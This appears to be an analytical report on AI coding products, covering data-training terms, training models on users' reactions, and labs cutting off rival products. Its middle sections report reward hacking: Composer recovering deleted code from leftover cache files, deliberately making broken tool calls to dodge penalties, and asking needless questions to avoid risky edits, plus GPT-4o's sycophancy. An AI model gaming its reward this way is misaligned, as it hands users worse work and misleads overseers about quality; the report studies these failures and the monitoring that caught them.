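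Synthetic tasks also need careful supervision. Composer 2.5 solved one by finding a leftover Python cache and working out the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to recover a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents, but a company that can't catch such shortcuts will train its model to search for leftover files.

A lab can also obtain records by agreement. *The Training Imperative* suggests that application builders could sell theirs to labs, and Anthropic has a programme for organisations willing to contribute sessions. Regulators could also force companies with a lot of data to share it, but Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that such rules can hurt customers. Their other work suggests one reason. If a lab expects what it learns from a new user to be worth $5, it can afford to lose up to $5 by offering that user a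 low price. If competitors get the same data, the user is worth less to the lab, and the discount may disappear.

### What the companies' terms allow

Labs and application builders mostly reserve the right to train on individuals' sessions unless the person opts out, and on businesses' sessions only if the business opts in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an opt-out for individuals who use ChatGPT or Codex and an opt-in for business plans and the API. The opt-in rule also covers staff who use Codex in a business workspace, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

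Anthropic asks individual users to choose whether it may train on their data. When it introduced this setting, existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The setting also covers Claude Code on personal plans (Anthropic, *Data usage*). GitHub moved to an opt-out in April 2026, which it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

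Cursor's equivalent is a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that when it's off, the company may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions. DeleteMe, a privacy company, says that people choose whether to turn it on when they create an account. A week before the product became Grok Build, Cursor's *Privacy and data* said that Privacy Mode was on by default for teams and also applied to Grok 4.5. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same promise not to train in a version dated 3 September, after SpaceX had bought Cursor.

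Google's terms for individuals are the hardest to determine. In June 2026 it moved individual users of its older coding tools to Antigravity, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. In *Antigravity data training opt out*, a post on Google's forum, a user quotes the Antigravity terms and asks how to refuse training, having found no way to do it. Another user complained in *Urgent* (February 2026) that the terms promised a setting for this but the app had only a switch for telemetry, the automatic reporting of how software is running. Google may have added the setting since. For businesses, Google's *Gemini Code Assist Standard と Enterprise がデータを使用する方法* rules out training on prompts and responses.

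| Company and customers | Training by default | How to change it | Retention and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Free, Pro, Max | User must choose | Privacy settings | Five years if training is allowed, 30 days if not |
| Anthropic: Team, Enterprise, API | No | Organisation can opt in | Normally 30 days; Enterprise can arrange zero retention |
| OpenAI: individuals | Yes | Privacy portal or data controls; separate Codex setting for full environments | No fixed period given; feedback can still be used after opting out |
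| OpenAI: Business, Enterprise, API | No | Organisation can opt in | Business exclusion also covers Codex |
| Google: Antigravity, individuals | Yes, according to users who cite its terms | Terms promise a setting, which a user couldn't find in February | Users can request deletion by email |
| Google: Code Assist Standard, Enterprise | No | No action needed | Google Cloud's data-processing terms apply |
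| GitHub Copilot: Free, Pro, Pro+ | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | Privacy settings; earlier opt-outs still count | Stored private repositories excluded; data may go to Microsoft |
| GitHub Copilot: Business, Enterprise | Not part of the April change | No action needed | Existing business terms continue |
| Cursor (Grok Build): individuals | Depends on choice at sign-up | Turn on Privacy Mode | With it off, Cursor may store code and prompts; no period given |
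| Cursor (Grok Build): teams | No | Administrators can lock Privacy Mode on | Outside labs keep nothing, with some exceptions |

Opting out of training has exceptions. OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use an individual's conversation that it flags for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. But Anthropic promises not to train on transcripts that users share when prompted after rating a Claude Code session. It can still use those transcripts to improve the harness, so a company can benefit from usage data without training a model on it.

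A company that promises not to train on users' data may still keep it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping users' data for 30 days for safety work, even for several companies with zero-retention agreements. Cursor keeps models that require data retention turned off until an administrator approves them. Its zero-retention agreements don't cover users who connect their own API keys, even though those users' requests still pass through Cursor's servers.

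### Who may train on one bug fix

Suppose a freelancer uses a Claude model to fix the shop's double shipping charge. If the freelancer works in Claude Code on a personal Pro plan with the training setting on, Anthropic may train on the session. On the shop's Team account, Anthropic may do so only if the shop agrees. In Grok Build with Privacy Mode on, the promise not to train covers both Anthropic and SpaceX. With Privacy Mode off, SpaceX may use the session to train its own models, though Anthropic's terms might restrict what SpaceX does with Claude's replies.

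These rules make owning a product more valuable than it would be if seeing the data were all that mattered. A lab that sells only API access can see a failed test or an angry message, but under Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms it can't train on either. To get that permission by default, it needs a product for individuals. A successful product for businesses doesn't help much, because Claude Code's business customers are excluded from that default too.

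The sessions a company may train on are a biased sample. Suppose 60 of 100 sessions come from businesses, whose data is excluded, and 40 come from individuals. If half of the individual sessions come from people who refuse, the company can train on 20. Those probably include many hobby projects and few of the huge private codebases where agents run into unusual problems. The company has therefore often promised not to use the rare cases that could make a large collection of data valuable.

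Consent is also complicated when the user doesn't own the code. The freelancer can accept the training terms on a personal account, but the code belongs to the shop. GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the files as it stores them, but it may still train on prompts and code snippets from an individual's Copilot sessions in a private repository. That limit was clear when Copilot used a few lines around the cursor, but an agent that searches the whole project can bring much more of the code into a session.

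### Checking what SpaceX collected

Customers also have to trust that a product follows its terms. In July 2026, researchers found that the original Grok Build terminal program was uploading whole codebases to SpaceX's cloud storage. Axios reports that in one test the program sent 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* objects that SpaceX didn't tell developers about the uploads or ask them to opt in. The uploaded files included passwords, access keys and each project's change history. The newsletter could see no good reason to upload the history, though it notes that the history might help train a model.

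SpaceX disabled default retention on 12 July and said it was deleting the coding data it had kept, according to CyberInsider. SpaceX also published the program's source code. Axios found several questions still open, including how many people the uploads affected, whether anyone had looked at the files, and how customers could confirm the deletion. The reports don't establish that SpaceX trained on the files.

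The Information reported a second case in October. *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* described a potential problem that Cursor engineers had discovered in the weeks before Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, launched in August. Cursor was developing Grok Bot for SpaceX, which had not yet finished buying the company. The investigation doesn't prove that confidential data reached SpaceX, or that SpaceX trained a model on it. But Cursor's engineers had to investigate even though they were much better placed than any customer to know where the data went.

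On its help page, Cursor raises the question of whether Privacy Mode stops SpaceX's AI unit from training on users' Grok Bot data, but answers only that Grok Bot is a separate product "with its own data flows". If a program's code is public, outsiders can check what data it sends from a developer's computer. To confirm that a company keeps its promises about training, an auditor would also need access to the company's storage and to records of what went into each model.

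## What happens when a model is trained on its users' reactions?

Training on users' reactions improves a coding model only if those reactions reflect good work. A coding product can record that a developer kept an edit, didn't complain and got a quick reply. The developer wants code that is correct, secure and easy to change later, but those qualities are much harder to record. The recorded signals are therefore proxies, or measurable substitutes, for what the developer wants. A model that scores well on a proxy without achieving the goal behind it is reward hacking.

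Suppose an agent has two ways to fix the shop that charges twice for shipping. The thorough fix moves the calculation to the checkout and changes four files. The quick fix subtracts one shipping charge if the address has changed, so it still overcharges customers who change their address twice. Developers keep 95% of the quick fixes but 90% of the thorough ones, because a few dislike such a large change. If each kept edit earns the same reward, training pushes the model towards the quick fix. The overcharged customers complain weeks later, after the company has calculated the reward.

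Silence from the developer is also hard to interpret. As *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains, a recorded reaction depends both on what the user thought and on whether the user bothered to react. With code, the user must also notice the fault:

$$P(\text{complaint}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{says so})$$

If 20% of sessions contain a fault, and developers notice half of these faults and mention 80% of those they notice, the product records complaints in 8% of sessions. If the model's faults then become slightly harder to spot, so that developers notice only 48.4% of them, complaints fall by about 3% even though the code is no better.

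Developers can accept code without noticing its bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show causation, but it gives little reason to treat acceptance as proof of quality.

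Acceptance may also be getting less informative, because an edit can count as kept even if nobody looked at it. Gergely reports Cursor data in *The Pulse* showing that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a small model that predicts a developer's next edit. The developer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

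$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. If developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70.

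Acceptance is a fairly good proxy here because the developer is already working on that part of the code and can read a short suggestion quickly. An agent that changes many files leaves the developer much more to check.

Tab also shows why this kind of training needs a product with many users. The training method works only if users are reacting to the current version of the model, so Cursor needs fresh data after every update. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a version and collect enough reactions for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours.

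### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its agent model, and called it "real-time RL". Training simulations can reproduce a developer's computer quite well, but the developer is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains on the reactions of real users instead.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Software in the product turns what users do into signals, and Cursor turns those signals into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights and runs the new model on CursorBench and other tests to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to customers. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

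Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. Cursor's harness team uses two measures that suggest what those signs might be. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of an agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to read the developer's replies. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent succeeded, and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign that it failed.

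Cursor tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5, the model before Composer 2, by giving different versions to different users. Agents' edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, and doesn't say how long an edit had to persist. The reward may have included some of these measures, in which case the test shows that training changed what it was meant to change, but not that the code improved. In the earlier example, making faults slightly less visible would reduce complaints by about as much.

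Still, users probably found the new version more pleasant to work with. Real-time RL also avoids the problem Cassano described, in which models cheat when they recognise a simulation. But a model can exploit the way Cursor calculates the reward.

### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls, because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call is worth zero.

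Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. Training never rewarded these calls directly, but whenever a real attempt failed, training made real attempts at similar tasks less likely, which made broken calls more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting those calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could be penalized for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question, which produced no code to judge. Composer learned to ask questions to put off risky edits.

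Sometimes a coding agent should ask a question before making edits. If a developer tells it to "fix shipping", it should probably ask whether the problem is the price or the delivery date. But because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the model still had an incentive to ask questions even when it was editing far too little. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but it hasn't published the new formula.

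In the simplified Tab example, making no suggestion also earns zero, which is deliberate because the developer hasn't asked for anything. With Composer, the developer has asked for a change, so a reward that doesn't penalize doing nothing can teach the model not to attempt the change.

Cursor argues that such cheating is more likely in real-time RL but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues say that people trying to get work done in the product are "less forgiving", and that each attempted hack becomes a bug report for the training system. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

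Cursor's argument is convincing for faults that interfere with users' work. A developer who gets three questions instead of a bug fix will probably complain. Yet Cursor says its own monitoring caught the excessive questions. Monitoring can also work in simulations, where Cursor used it to catch Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files.

Users also can't report faults they haven't seen. Suppose an agent removes an error message by making the program ignore the error. The program runs and the developer moves on to the next feature, which is a strong sign of success by the harness team's standard.

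### Praise for the wrong answers

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' approval. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

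According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

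A coding agent could please its users in a similar way. If a developer wrongly blames the tax code for the double shipping charge, an agreeable agent might edit the tax code. The developer may prefer that reply to one that politely disagrees, at least until another customer reports being charged twice.

Meta found related problems in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these chatbots. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased users' engagement in week-long tests, so training on data from a live product can achieve what a company wants from it.

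The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for RL. Users often saved the thumbs-up for the final answer rather than giving one after a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward favoured questions instead. Whether the model asked too much or too little depended on what the company chose to record.

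Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The predictor could therefore reward flattery.

Meta's version 12 beat the comparison model about 70% of the time according to the reward model, but real users' engagement fell. Afterwards Meta aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and used predicted reactions only to help choose which replies to train on. Engagement is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people, but measuring it separately from the reward showed Meta that the training had missed its target. Cursor's published results for Composer 1.5 include no separate measure of code quality.

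### Code can last and still need fixing

A high Keep Rate can coexist with more bugs. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects over 13 months. By the end, 75.8% of agent-written lines had survived unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. After adjusting for project and file type, they found no significant difference in how quickly later commits changed or removed the two kinds of lines.

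But developers and agents corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate than human-written ones. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents also introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as people did, based on an automatic scanner's count. A company that looked only at the raw survival rate would conclude that agents write better code than people.

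The bug-fix result is less certain than it looks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Whether agent code seemed to need more corrections depended on how the researchers identified bug fixes. Rules that look for keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human judgements, while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did. The study also found that code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent, showed no robust difference.

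Xia and Miller labeled commits using rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their labels closely matched one author's on a sample of 100 commits, but another method might still give a figure other than 49%. The security warnings don't depend on those labels, though some may be false alarms.

Averages also hide differences between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days after merging and found that, on several measures, agents differed more from one another than from people. None of these studies compares a model before and after training on users' reactions. Cursor could make that comparison by measuring how often developers later fix code written by successive versions of Composer.

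Tests miss long-term problems too. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) evaluated 23 combinations of models and settings on a series of changes designed to reveal whether they kept code maintainable. On average, they succeeded in 36.2% of cases, and the best succeeded in 57.1%. A company that replaced users' reactions with tests would lose some information about what developers want and still wouldn't reliably get maintainable code.

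Problems that appear late are especially hard to include in training because Cursor updates its model so often. If a developer discovers a bug after three weeks, Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on reactions to an older version makes learning harder and increases the risk of overdoing a behaviour that has stopped helping. Frequent updates therefore favour reactions that arrive quickly. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring slower but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work.

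A company could still use bugs found late by turning them into practice tasks, or by stopping new releases if the rate of later fixes rises. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, not just one positive reaction. This lets the company see which behaviour a model is exploiting and adjust the reward.

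### Which faults come from integration?

Cursor was still independent when it trained Composer 1.5, so ownership by a lab did not cause the broken calls or excessive questions. Cognition, another application builder, had a similar problem while training SWE-Check, a model that looks for bugs in new code. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition rewarded the model for finding known bugs and penalised it for being slow.

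Cognition based the time penalty on how long its own staff waited before switching away. If 30% of them had left by a certain time, for example, the penalty for taking that long would be around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Cognition trained the model for both bug-finding and speed from the start, it tended to become very fast but do shallow analysis that missed real bugs. Cognition got better results by training it to find bugs first and adding the time penalty only in a short second phase. Even then, cutting the delay far enough made the model worse at finding bugs.

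Cognition could see that trade-off because it had a list of real bugs to check against. If it had measured only waiting time and user satisfaction, it might have mistaken shallow analysis for an improvement. Cursor's 10.3% fall in latency is hard to judge for the same reason.

The basic method doesn't require a frontier lab either. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code suggestions. A modified editor plug-in records a suggestion as accepted if the developer presses Tab, and as rejected if they make other edits or don't press Tab within ten seconds. A careful developer who accepts after eleven seconds would count as having rejected it. Training on these labels could teach a model to prefer suggestions that people can approve without much thought.

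Application builders that rent their models can also end up favouring a pleasing agent over a careful one if, like Heule and Katz, they choose prompts and tools by testing which versions users like. The effect is probably weaker than with RL, because people choose among a few versions of the harness, while RL adjusts the model directly.

Composer's faults mostly affected Cursor's own customers. A lab that sells both a coding product and the model behind it can spread a fault much further. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude on users' reactions in Claude Code, where its terms allow it, and the model learned to skip checks that users find slow. The model would also skip those checks for every company that built on it through the API, even if that company's customers preferred slower, more careful work. Improvements would spread in the same way.

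Labs and builders both have a commercial reason to favour users' reactions over long-term quality. A quick, agreeable agent helps keep customers now, and those customers pay for most of the later bug fixes and may not trace the bugs to the agent. A builder that sells several labs' models could gain from publishing how often each model's code needs fixing. It has less reason to do so once it trains its own model, because that model might compare badly.

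Separating labs from coding products would stop one company from both collecting users' reactions and training the model that everyone else buys. It wouldn't stop the product's new owner from training a published model on its users' reactions, as Cursor did with Composer. Requiring companies to report how often developers later fix each model version's code would cover both kinds of company, provided they all counted fixes the same way.

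## Do labs use model supply against rival products?

Since June 2025, Anthropic has cut off Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI from its models, and OpenAI has given notice to Cursor. Anthropic has also stopped outside harnesses from using its cheap subscriptions. Critics see these decisions as foreclosure, which means harming a rival by denying, degrading or overpricing an input it needs. The labs mostly say they were protecting their models or coping with a shortage of computing power.

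### When a cut-off pays

A lab that cuts off a competing product loses what that product was paying. Suppose it earns a monthly profit of *w* on each user of the rival product and *r* on each user of its own. If the rival has *N* users and a share *s* of them switch to the lab's product, the lab's profit changes by:

$$N(sr - w)$$

Cutting off the rival pays if *s* is greater than *w*/*r*. With *w* = $20 and *r* = $50, more than 40% of the users have to switch. If the rival has 100,000 users, the lab gives up $2 million a month. It gets back $1.5 million if 30% of them switch and $2.5 million if half do.

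Other effects of the cut-off can move that threshold a long way:

| What else happens | Share of users who must switch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Other builders lose trust and take away business worth $500,000 a month | 50% |
| 30% of the rival's users keep using the model there through their own API keys | 28% |
| The lab can sell the computing power it frees for $15 a user | 14% |

The last row describes a shortage of computing power. Each user the lab drops costs it only $5, because another customer pays $15 for the same capacity. A user who switches to the lab's product needs that capacity too, so the gain from each one falls from $50 to $35. The lab therefore breaks even if about 14% of the dropped users switch (5/35). A shortage gives the lab a more believable excuse for cutting off a rival and a stronger incentive to do it.

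Rival suppliers affect *s* itself. In a product that offers several labs' models, a user who loses access to one lab's models can switch to another's and stay. The lab that withdrew its models gains nothing from that user, or from one who leaves for a third company's product.

A cut-off can also stop a competitor from copying the model. If the lab values that protection at $5 a user, the threshold in the first row falls to 30%. Because a cut-off can serve both purposes, evidence that a lab profited from one doesn't establish its motive.

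### What the contracts forbid

Labs' terms give them grounds to refuse some customers. As described earlier, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to develop competing models, and Anthropic also forbids competing products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* (January 2026) quoted Anthropic's terms, which also prohibit using the service "to train competing AI models" and any attempt to "reverse engineer or duplicate" it. OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar to its own.

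Anthropic doesn't enforce its ban on competing products against everyone, since it supplies Cursor and other competitors of Claude Code. But a builder can't be sure Anthropic will stay lenient.

The bans on training also give Anthropic an advantage over independent builders. Anthropic may train on Claude's replies in Claude Code when the user allows it. An independent builder with a similar record of a Claude session and the same permission from the user can't use those replies to train a competing model. The builder could keep only the user's request and the project's tests, and have an open model attempt the task from scratch. That would avoid copying Claude's text, but the broader ban on competing products might still cover it.

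Labs have a good reason to forbid training on their models' replies. At the listed price for Fable 5.1, a billion tokens of replies cost $50,000 plus the cost of the prompts, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Coding products are an especially good source of such replies. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, points out that Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of them, covering debugging, code review and tool use.

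Labs face the same restriction when they rent a competitor's model. SpaceX can't freely train Grok on replies from Claude and GPT models in Grok Build. But a lab always has its own model's sessions to learn from, while a builder without a model has to start from an open one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf was an independent coding product when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy it for $3 billion. Days later, in early June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's statement, which now appears as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

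Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough to meet demand. It removed the affected models for free and trial users who didn't supply their own API keys. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf had earlier lacked direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, though competitors such as Cursor and Devin had it.

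Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said Anthropic had limited computing power and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

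The shortage was probably real, but it explains only why some customer had to get less. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and its competitors were getting the newer models. Windsurf's expected change of owner explains much better why Anthropic reduced Windsurf's supply rather than another customer's.

Later events also fit that explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had a reasonable objection to supplying OpenAI, but it acted on a report about a deal that had not closed, and Windsurf's customers lost models as a result. Waiting for the purchase to close would have protected Anthropic nearly as well, unless it feared that Windsurf was already passing information to OpenAI, and Kaplan gave no sign of that.

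### Labs cut off other labs

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes the spokesperson calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Reports of the decision mention no advance notice.

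OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was "industry standard". Anthropic partly agreed and, according to The American Bazaar, promised OpenAI continued access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Such tests are hard to separate from using Claude to help develop a competitor, because a lab that sees Claude beat its model on a benchmark will naturally try to fix that weakness. Still, the damage to competition seems small. OpenAI wasn't selling Claude in Codex, so no customer lost a choice of model, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August as planned.

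xAI depended on Claude more heavily. In January 2026, its engineers found that Claude models had stopped responding in Cursor, which they used for their own work. Co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude deepening rivalry in the AI race* quotes Wu's prediction that xAI would "take a hit on productivity" but would now have to develop its own coding products and models. It launched the first Grok Build four months later, so Anthropic may have hurried a competitor into the market.

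Anthropic had reason to worry about how xAI trained its models, not only about xAI's productivity. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays a report by The Information that xAI had trained a coding model directly on Claude's replies for months. After the January cut-off, xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. If so, Anthropic's suspicion was justified, but cutting off the official accounts didn't stop xAI from using Claude.

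Anthropic cut off Claude access for one Cursor customer, a lab that was using Claude to build a competing model, but not for Cursor's other customers. Refusing to supply such a lab is easier to defend than refusing to supply a company that only wants to sell Claude to developers.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Cursor was then both a successful coding product and part of a rival lab. It could keep the models it had until the cutoff, but it would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra, or any later one.

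OpenAI's distrust had some basis in the breaches described earlier, one of them by Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it relies on custom contracts with large partners to enforce its terms and keep the use of its models safe at scale. Such a contract is less useful to a supplier that doesn't expect the customer to keep it. OpenAI said it felt "a new level of accountability" for how customers would use Astra because AI was becoming more capable.

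The timing is understandable too. If OpenAI had let its limited cancellation window pass while negotiating, it could have lost the right to cancel and most of its bargaining power. A company in that position might give notice even if it hoped to reach a new agreement.

But OpenAI also stood to gain customers. IDC argued in September that removing Cursor as a leading alternative would strengthen Codex, and that this helped explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue from Cursor. IDC considered the risk of distillation real, but noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

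OpenAI's stated reason doesn't fully explain why its plan would have let developers keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. Their requests would still have passed through Cursor's servers, so SpaceX could still have collected the replies. IDC argues that OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each developer, making it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms. Fewer replies would probably have passed through Cursor as well. But the arrangement makes at least as much sense commercially, because OpenAI would have kept some of its revenue while Cursor lost the convenience of handling model selection and billing itself.

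When 12 November arrived, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it, and Ehsan reports that the extension had no end date. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, which now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the agreement has stronger protections for how customers use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made the agreement possible. OpenAI didn't say what the protections were.

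OpenAI could have let the deadline pass if it had mainly wanted to weaken Cursor. Instead it settled for better protections, which is evidence that its concern about misuse was sincere. It may also have decided that too few developers would move to Codex, or used the threat to get better terms. These explanations could all be true, and only the contract would show how much each side gave up.

Cursor's customers still faced 96 days of uncertainty between the notice and the agreement. A business choosing a coding product that autumn had to consider that Cursor might soon lose OpenAI's models, a risk Codex did not share. A lab can therefore win customers by threatening to cut off a rival's access to its models, even if it never does so.

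### Cheap subscriptions for the lab's own harness

A lab can also disadvantage rival products by charging less for its model inside its own products. Anthropic's flat-rate Claude subscriptions cover Claude Code. Some outside harnesses, including OpenCode, had let subscribers use the same plans by labelling their requests as if they came from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026, in the same week as the xAI cut-off.

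Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team gave technical reasons, saying that outside harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. The new safeguards also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans. Auld says in *xAI Cursor* that another agent, OpenClaw, also lost access.

Developers could still use Claude in OpenCode by paying for the API, but that can cost far more. VentureBeat quotes a programmer who said it was easy to use over $1,000 worth of tokens, at API prices, in a month of Claude Code. The largest subscription cost $200. For a subscriber who used $1,000 worth of tokens, a shipping fix that costs $3.50 through the API would cost 70 cents.

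Anthropic could still make money on subscriptions. Suppose running the model costs a quarter of the API price, the same ratio as in Amodei's invented example. Four people each pay $200 a month. One uses $1,000 of tokens at API prices and the other three use $300 each.

| | Lab | Builder that buys through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Income from four subscribers | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of the model | $475 | $1,900 |
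| Profit or loss | $325 profit | $1,100 loss |

The lab can offer this plan indefinitely, while the builder has to raise its price, limit use or move users to a cheaper model. This is the margin squeeze described earlier, applied to subscriptions.

Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and some then faced much higher prices. The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness* describes a consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences, or $21 a month each. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million at renewal, or $156 a month each. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher than the year before, and its chief digital officer said, "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

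These cases show how a price gap can move customers to a lab's product, but Anthropic's API prices may not have caused the increases. The consulting firm bargained Cursor down to $250,000, so Cursor's first offer did not simply pass on its token costs. The same article cites data from the routing company Weave showing that Cursor bills had risen less than Claude Code bills over the previous six months.

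Anthropic also had a fair reason to protect its subscriptions. A flat price works only if the lab can predict how much subscribers will use the service. Claude Code limits how fast a subscriber uses tokens, while an agent in an outside harness could run all night. One developer quoted by VentureBeat called the crackdown about as gentle as possible, since Anthropic didn't charge people for their past use.

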